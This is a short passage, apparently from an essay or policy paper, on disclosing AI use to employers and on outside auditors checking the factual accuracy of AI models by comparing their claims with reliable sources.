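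Telling employers about AI use may also restore some of the value of careful writing. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good human-written letters more. This would work only as long as recruiters could tell which letters applicants had written themselves, and applicants who used AI would have a reason to deny it.

Outside auditors can check an AI more thoroughly than any single user can, by asking it thousands of questions and comparing the answers with reliable sources. This seems technically feasible. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract factual claims from the conversations and check them against the web. They found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Users could learn from an audit which models deserve more trust, but the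 researchers did not test whether publishing the results would lead users to switch models or companies to improve them.
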